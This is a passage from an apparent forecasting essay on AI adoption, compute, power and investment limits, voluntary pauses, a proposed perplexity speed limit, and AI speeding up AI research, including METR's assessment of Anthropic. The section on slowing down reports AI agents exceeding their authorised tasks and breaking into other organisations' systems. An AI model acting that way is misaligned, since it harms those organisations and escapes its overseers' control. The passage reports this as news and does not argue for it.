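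Short-term dips can also mislead a forecaster. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old Census question, titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", in which the rate for firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% to 12%. Willison calculates that the rate for these firms on the broader question then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

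### Fast on revenue, slow on firm counts

AI company revenue measures how much customers pay, which can grow quickly even when few new customers arrive. Epoch AI's combined revenue figure for OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. The Census share grew only 1.27-fold between mid-January and late August, from 18.2% to 23.2%.

Both can be right, because:

revenue = number of customers × average spending per customer

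If all the revenue had come from US businesses, average spending would have grown by 3.5 / 1.27, or nearly threefold. The true figure differs because some revenue came from consumers and foreign firms. Still, a business that tries a free chatbot once in two weeks counts as much in the Census series as a bank that spends millions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of AI users paid nothing or less than $100 a month.

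Revenue can also rise without more finished work, for example if a new model uses twice as many tokens to do the same job, and it can understate use when prices fall. A deployment forecast should therefore include both the number of firms using AI, to measure how widely it has spread, and revenue, to measure how intensively customers use it.

### Stages by kind of work

National averages combine kinds of work that are years apart in adopting AI. Customer support, for example, adopted AI early and then partly went back to human staff. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started hiring people for support again.

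Research is harder to delegate to AI agents than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The stages and obstacles in the table are judgements.

| Kind of work | Stage in 2026 | Main obstacle | Example |
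|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Routine at AI companies, spreading elsewhere | Human review and old code | 10% of firms in McKinsey's survey are scaling agents in software engineering (IDM) |
| Customer support | Routine for simple questions | Unusual cases and liability for wrong answers | Klarna's assistant, followed by new hiring |
| Legal and financial documents | Drafting and analysis, with a professional responsible | One invented fact can ruin a document | 42% of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey use it for financial analysis and planning, up from 18% in 2024 (The Tribune) |
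| Scientific research | Routine for some coding and mathematics, on trial for the rest | Judging which results matter, and laboratory work | None of six models met the employee standard (Epoch AI) |
| Medicine | Common in some offices, rarely unsupervised with patients | Liability and regulation | 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October (Kent Applied) |
| Driving and robotics | Paid robotaxis in some cities | Rare accidents and the cost of hardware | Waymo's fleet of roughly 4,000 cars |

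The health care rate is above the national average, even though the field is heavily regulated. The Census question counts AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write its newsletter is included. The sector also covers child care, and nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

AI adoption in information and finance is well above the average, at 39.7% and 33.9% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Both mostly handle documents and data that are already on computers. Manufacturing came last in McKinsey's survey, with 3% of respondents saying their firms were scaling agents there.

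### Fitting an adoption curve

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-curve, because only a few firms adopt it at first, then many do, and finally few are left that want it. The logistic curve that METR fits to success rates works here too, with an adjustable ceiling:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + r·t))

A is the share of firms using AI after t months, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and a sets the starting point. As with log-odds, rearranging this gives a straight line:

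ln(A / (K − A)) = a + r·t

Once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling, two readings are enough to fit the line. With rounded Census figures of 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026, and a ceiling of 100%, the left side rises from −1.52 to −1.27 in eight months, or 0.031 a month. At that rate, it reaches about 0.4 after another 53 months, at the end of 2030, which corresponds to 60% of firms using AI.

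The table repeats this for other ceilings. It also gives a second fit using the unrounded 17.3% for mid-November 2025 and the 24.6% for early October 2026, the last reading before the change to "Super Intelligence".

| Ceiling | End of 2027, first fit | End of 2027, second fit | End of 2030, first fit | End of 2030, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 31% | 35% | 44% | 47% |
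| 80% | 32% | 37% | 55% | 65% |
| 100% | 32% | 38% | 60% | 73% |

The result for 2030 ranges from 30% to 73%, mostly because of the ceiling, which two early readings aren't enough to estimate. All four curves in the first fit predict about 23% for early October 2026, so the actual 24.6% doesn't help choose between ceilings, though it does show that growth was faster than expected. A ceiling of 30% would be easy to rule out by the end of 2027, but it would take much longer to tell 80% from 100%.

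A ceiling of 30% looks too low, since firms with at least 250 employees had already passed 40% and the smallest firms were at 23%. A ceiling of 100% is also doubtful, because some small businesses may never have a use for AI that they would report. A reasonable central range for the end of 2030 is 45% to 65%, provided the Bureau doesn't broaden its question again.

Firms' own plans can help check a forecast for the next six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. In the winter survey by Bonney and colleagues, firms' plans implied a rate of 22% six months later, and the July readings were 21.5% and 21.8%. But TechInformed reports that adoption was at first below firms' expectations and then above them, before the two converged in late 2025.

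### Whether AI will spread like electricity

All of these curves count firms that use AI at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that deeper use will take much longer, and that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Better models speed up the first step, but people and organisations limit the speed of the other two.

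"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners had to rearrange the factory floor and change how they hired and trained people, and they could learn how to do this only by trying it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect especially slow progress where errors are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

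The usual reply is that software agents need no new wires, motors or buildings. They run on computers that firms already own, and a manager can start using an agent the same day. Agents can also do part of the installation themselves, for example by writing the software that connects two old databases. thezvi describes a user, Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with 70 hours of screen time. Claude Fable estimated that the work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. A model's estimate of its own usefulness is weak evidence, but even a tenth of that saving would make many integration projects much cheaper.

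The reply is convincing for technical obstacles but much less so for the others, since an agent can't give itself permission to see patients' records or accept legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Agents could draft the safety case for a hospital committee, but the committee would still have to meet to consider it.

The two views imply different growth rates. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, estimates that electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900 and roughly half about two decades later. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate of about 0.15 a year. The two Census fits with the same ceiling give 0.38 and 0.50 a year, around three times as fast.

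The measures aren't equivalent, because David's counts how much of the work electricity did and the Census counts firms with any AI use. A better starting point is Todd's figure that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That share would reach about 11% by the end of 2030 at the speed of electrification, or 28% to 43% at the Census rates.

For software and office documents, the faster rates seem more plausible, since agents can remove many of the technical delays and a person can check the result before anyone relies on it. For medicine and robotics, a rate much closer to that of electrification is more appropriate. The overall share at the end of 2027 will give an early indication of which precedent fits better, since it would be about 8% at the speed of electrification and 11% to 14% at the Census rates.

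## Setting limits from chips, power, money, law and deliberate pauses

The trends in capability and adoption can continue only if developers keep getting more computing power. A forecaster can use published figures on chips, electricity and spending to check whether developers will get it. Laws and voluntary pauses could also slow AI down, but they depend partly on decisions that nobody has made yet.

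### Converting totals into yearly growth

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They say it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the recent rate of 5 times a year continues.

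These totals are easier to compare as yearly rates. If compute grows by a factor G over n years, the yearly factor is:

g = G^(1/n)

The table assumes five years of growth from 2025.

| Growth by 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 125-fold | 2.6 times |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0 times |
| 3,000-fold | 5.0 times |

Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. A 1,000-fold increase from 2025 to 2030 would continue the trend at its lower end, while a 125-fold increase would be a clear slowdown. Compute could reach the 125-fold level by growing steadily at 2.6 times a year, or by growing 5 times a year until 2028 and then stopping. A forecast for 2028 needs to specify which path it assumes, because steady growth would give only an 18-fold increase by then.

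Slower growth in compute doesn't slow capability in proportion, because developers also learn to get more out of each calculation. Bengio and colleagues put this efficiency gain at 2 to 6 times a year. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency grows by a factor a each year. If compute growth falls from 5 to 2.6 times a year, capability grows at this fraction of its old pace:

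(ln 2.6 + ln a) / (ln 5 + ln a)

The result is 72% for a = 2 and 81% for a = 6. Growth of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall to 10 or 11 points, and a four-month doubling time for the time horizon would lengthen to 5–5.5 months. The slowdown could be worse, since Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need more compute to discover better methods.

### Chips, power, data and investment

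The table gives the main physical and financial limits. The spending figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which adds up the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The findings on memory come from the rating agency Moody's, as reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The size of the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. The years in the last column are judgements.

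| Limit | Current figure | Planned or projected | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed AI computing capacity grows about 2.3 times a year (Epoch AI) | Buyers have reserved nearly all AI memory for 2027 and 2028 (Key4biz) | 2027 or 2028 |
| Power | About 0.95 gigawatts (GW) at the largest data centre (Epoch AI) | About 10 GW for the largest training run in 2030 (Epoch AI) | 2028 to 2030 |
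| Data | 10^14 to 10^15 tokens of public human text (Epoch AI) | More images, video and AI-generated data | 2027 for text alone; probably after 2030 for all data |
| Investment | $720 billion to $740 billion by four companies in 2026 (Fitzgerald) | About $1 trillion in 2027 (Fitzgerald) | 2028 |

AI chips need very fast memory beside them, or they spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory makers can't add much supply quickly because a new factory takes years to build. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI servers will rise 81%, from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027. Part of that increase comes from higher memory prices. If servers cost 20% more, for example, 81% more money would buy only 51% more of them. A Gartner analyst thinks the price rises could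 last into 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*.

New chips also take a long time to reach data centres in large numbers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems in 2029, although Nvidia announced them for 2027. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot about the computing power available in 2029 from chips that companies have already announced.

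The 1,000-fold projection also looks doubtful given the number of chips. In 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. If that capacity grows 2.3 times a year, it will be 64 times as large after five years. A training run 1,000 times as large, lasting as long as today's, would then need about 39% of it. That seems implausible while several rivals are training their own models and serving customers. If no run can take more than 10%, the largest possible increase is about 257-fold, or 3 times a year. That limit is much closer to the 125-fold figure, though faster chip production would raise it.

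Electricity may be a tighter limit locally than nationally. The largest data centre in September, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of capacity, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would have to grow about 74% a year to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Developers can avoid needing so much power at one site by splitting a training run between sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. SpaceX, which owns Colossus, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

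A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, Key4biz reports. A European project that applies in 2027 might therefore still have no grid power at the end of 2030. Many American developers are building their own power supply instead. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* describes power as unlikely to limit training before 2028 and suggests solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas as ways around the queues. But construction delays are already affecting spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

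Estimates of total electricity use need checking too. *AI in 2030* gives a worked example in which AI data centres use 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and their use doubles every year, reaching 640 TWh in 2030, or 2.4% of world demand. But doubling every year from 2023 to 2030 means seven doublings, which gives 1,280 TWh, or nearly 5%.

Data is probably the weakest of these limits. Training sets have grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so developers could use up public human-written text around 2027. Images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold, enough for another 2.3 years at that rate. Models can also generate training data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Generated data works well for mathematics and coding tasks whose answers can be checked, but nobody knows how well it works for subjects without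 clear answers.

### Whether companies can keep paying

The four large technology companies invested almost all the cash their businesses generated in the first nine months of 2026. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, they invested $496.7 billion, up 93% from a year earlier, while their operations brought in $498 billion. In the same months of 2025, they had $144.3 billion left over after investing.

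Operating cash grew by 24% over that year. If it grows at the same rate again, it will reach roughly $820 billion in 2027, about $180 billion short if the companies spend $1 trillion. Bank of America forecasts higher spending, of $1,163 billion, and a gap of $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

The companies can raise money to cover a gap that size for a year or two. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). But investors are less enthusiastic than they were. The four companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. Moody's thinks most of the big cloud companies can take on more debt but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their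 spending.

Existing contracts make a sudden fall in spending in 2027 less likely. In mid-2026 the four companies and Oracle had about $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly didn't count as debt, including around $1 trillion of data-centre leases that hadn't started. If AI revenue disappoints, they would still owe much of this money, so they would probably start by cutting new projects planned for 2028 and later.

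Growth in spending can be converted into growth in computing power:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Spending grew 93% in 2026, so it bought roughly 2.5 times as much computing power as in 2025. If spending rose from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, it would buy only 1.8 times as much as in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a faster forecast from the research firm TrendForce, in which spending by nine American and Chinese companies rises 60%, enough to buy about 2.1 times as much. Both increases are smaller than the 2.3-fold annual growth in installed capacity to date, and higher memory prices could reduce them further.

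These calculations are rough because the companies' spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Still, the calculations make another year of full-speed growth in 2027 look less certain than the record spending suggests.

### From a planned data centre to the revenue it needs

Suppose a company announces a data centre with a capacity of 1 GW. If it uses 80% of that on average, its yearly electricity use is:

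1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7 TWh

That is about as much as 650,000 American homes use. At $70 per megawatt-hour, it costs about $0.5 billion a year.

Suppose also that the data centre costs $50 billion to build and equip. Google says 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres. If the same split applies here and the buildings last 20 years, the yearly costs are as shown below.

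| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment: $32.5 billion over 6 years | $5.4 billion |
| Buildings: $17.5 billion over 20 years | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion |
| Staff and maintenance (assumed) | $0.5 billion |
| 10% return for investors | $5.0 billion |
| Total | $12.3 billion |

An AI company that spends half its revenue on computing would need about $25 billion a year in revenue to rent the whole data centre. Doubling the electricity price adds only 4% to the total cost, so developers can afford to pay more for power that arrives sooner. The lifespan of the servers matters far more, because the cost rises by 44% if they become obsolete after three years instead of six.

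Forecasters can use the same method to check a whole industry's plans. A year's investment of $1 trillion would pay for 20 such data centres, which would need $490 billion a year in AI revenue. If AI has to cover only 60% of the investment and other business covers the rest, the AI revenue needed falls to about $295 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August, so AI revenue would have to nearly triple to support that one year of investment. That is possible at recent growth rates, but investment in later years would add more costs. Gartner warned in October that companies could have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030 if investment continued at its current pace.

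### Slowing down by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents went beyond their authorised tasks and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks in August on the latest models it was preparing for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

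In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

These pauses seem to have delayed products by only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about three to seven weeks after it had meant to release 6.1. Investment plans also hardly changed. Between July and October, the top of the four companies' combined investment range for 2026 fell by only $5 billion, because Microsoft's data-centre capacity was late. However, Fitzgerald's $1 trillion forecast assumes no serious slowdown by agreement.

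Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for such an agreement in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a company that supports a joint slowdown plans to slow down on its own.

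Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a faulty product without an agreement. It answers Amodei's worry about racing less well, because a cautious company can still lose customers to a less cautious one. President Trump also rejected a slowdown (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI*, 2026). He and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors.

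In a forecast, a slowdown needs a probability, a length and an estimate of how much progress it stops. A pause at one company may hardly affect the best available model if its rivals keep working. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year from 2027 to 2030 that the leading developers jointly stop training for six months. The chance of at least one such pause over the four years is:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

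If researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, it might delay progress by only four months. With a four-month doubling time, time horizons would be half as long as without the pause. A single forecast that averaged the outcomes with and without a pause would show a delay of about six weeks, which matches neither outcome, so a joint pause should have its own branch.

### A proposed speed limit

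An agreement to slow down also needs a way to measure progress. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each actual next token i a probability p_i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is:

−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

Lower scores mean better predictions. Pachocki's scores are for base models, which have not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions, and the test text is OpenAI's internal code.

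| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is having a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He doesn't propose a number for the first limit.

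A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, because perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods. Microsoft has already published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test text and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Most companies don't have access to that text, and they use different tokenizers, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable.

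Perplexity's bigger weakness as a measure is that it misses improvements from reasoning and later training. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit would work better now that base models are improving quickly again, but developers could respond by focusing more on reasoning. A useful agreement would probably need a second measure, such as performance on long tasks.

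Anthropic hadn't published its scores by late November. The legally restricted period after its stock-market listing ends on 14 December, so its silence until then is weak evidence about whether it supports the proposal.

### Laws that take effect before 2031

Several AI laws take effect during the forecast period. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the European dates.

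| Date | Law | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act: safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers | Mostly paperwork |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | Could slow deployment in Europe |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Could slow deployment in Europe |
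| 2028 | Illinois audits of AI developers | Mostly paperwork, unless a bad audit can stop a release |

The New York law could still matter indirectly if a serious incident report leads politicians to pass stricter rules. The European duties are more likely to affect use than capability. A company that screens job applicants with AI, for example, will need risk controls, records and human oversight. Meeting these requirements could delay a launch in Europe by months, but it wouldn't stop the developer from training a better model.

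For medical AI, the existing approval process may matter more than the 2028 date. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems matching doctors in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A system that reached that point at the end of 2026 might not be in wide use until 2030 or later, even without the new duties.

Legal dates can also move. In 2026, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, shortly before the first were due to start. A forecast should therefore allow some chance of another delay.

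Rules on construction and trade could affect capability more than any law in the table. Key4biz interprets the US midterm elections as a demand for stricter regulation of data centres, and new local limits on building them would directly reduce the supply of computing power. American export controls already ban direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. However, Chinese developers can still rent computing power in foreign data centres, so a forecast for China needs to include that access as well as the chips in the country.

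## Deciding how much AI speeds up AI research

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If this produces better models sooner, those models can speed up the next round of research. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, though some use the term only for AI that designs its successor without human help.

Forecasts for 2030 depend more on how much AI speeds up AI research than on any other assumption. Suppose two forecasters both start from a top Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 173 at the end of 2026 and a growth rate of 14 points a year. One keeps the rate constant, and the other raises it by half every year, starting in 2027, to account for AI speeding up research. Their forecasts for the end of 2027 are close, at 187 and 194, but their forecasts for the end of 2030 are 229 and about 344. At five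 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the second forecaster expects 23 more doublings than the first by the end of 2030.

### Why faster staff don't mean equally fast progress

A simple model treats research output as the product of labour and computing power:

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

R is research output, L is the useful work that staff and their AI agents do, and C is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with computing power.

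Suppose a is 0.5 and AI lets staff do 12 times as much work. If computing power stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Researchers can design experiments 12 times as fast, but they still have to wait for the chips to run them.

Overall progress speeds up even less, because models also improve when developers train them with more computing power. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what each calculation achieves, methods account for ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5), or 41%, of progress. As long as training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the speed of progress is:

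0.59 + 0.41 × R

With R at 3.5, progress is about twice as fast as before, even though staff are doing 12 times as much work.

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model did report being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR saw the polls and considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The example's neat result therefore doesn't confirm anything, especially as the 0.5 is an assumption.

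Counting code isn't a much better measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this increase into several standard economic models and estimated with each that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The assumption looks weak because Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than finished releases.

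*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes an OpenAI survey in which 101 people in its research organisation said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The two answers are enough to estimate a. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply labour by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. If a full team with agents and 70% of its computing power also does equally well, then:

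1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1

This makes *a* about 0.41, so agents raise research output by a factor of 1.67^0.41, or 1.23. In the formula for overall progress, that is a speed-up of only about 9%. The result is rough, because the question was hypothetical and people may not like to say they would trade away colleagues. But it is far below 12, even though OpenAI's agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day by October. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

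### When the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research a lot without starting a runaway process. A runaway process requires each improvement to make the next one quicker, even if the developer adds no more chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models.

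Each stage can have a number. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of a developer's methods multiplies research labour by 2^m. By the first formula, this multiplies research output by 2^(a×m). But the easiest discoveries come first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^b times as much research as the last one. Compared with the previous doubling, the next one takes this fraction of the time:

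2^(b − a×m)

The loop sustains itself when a × m is greater than b. Suppose a is 0.5 and m is 2. If b is 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows down unless the company keeps buying chips. Nobody knows b well enough to tell which case is right.

Davidson thinks recent evidence from Anthropic implies a much higher m than he had assumed, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in research labour. He also thinks b may be a little lower, since reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while.

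Davidson changed his mind less about whether computing power will limit progress. If progress has already doubled mainly through extra labour, the strongest claims some economists make about bottlenecks must be wrong. For instance, if experiments limited AI research as tightly as human review limits software, no amount of extra labour could have doubled progress. But the bottleneck could appear later, as labour keeps growing faster than computing power. Some better methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that runaway progress afterwards is far from inevitable.

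Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) points out that AI research has the same weak links as other partly automated jobs, so m could also fall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they held about 15 interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of gains in training efficiency, and internal estimates of which staff had contributed what (thezvi). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

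METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic thus made about two years of progress in one, relative to the earlier pace. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

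The result depends a lot on which models METR included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, without some of the newest unreleased models. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the real acceleration is probably closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would make 1.9 the better figure.

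METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI-attributable acceleration, meaning how many times faster progress runs because of AI, is then:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The table repeats this for the other measurements. It also includes a share of 50%, the lowest that would fit METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

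| Measured acceleration | If AI caused 80% of it | If AI caused 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 2.5 | 1.95 |

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. His first reason is fair, but the public still has to take the number on trust. He also promised a report "in the coming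 weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands under its safety policy.

METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

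The people who made the 80% guess had seen more of the evidence than any other outsiders, so their guess deserves more weight than one based on public data. It is still a guess, because many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them.

### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived the same 1.7 and calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. A company would rather have an SAR and no human researchers than the best human researchers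 and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than staff doing 1.7 times as much work. In the formulas above, with a at 0.5, it would require 2.7 times as much research output and more than seven times as much labour.

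The group used several methods to estimate when an SAR will arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste (its ability to choose worthwhile experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much more uplift each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
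| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

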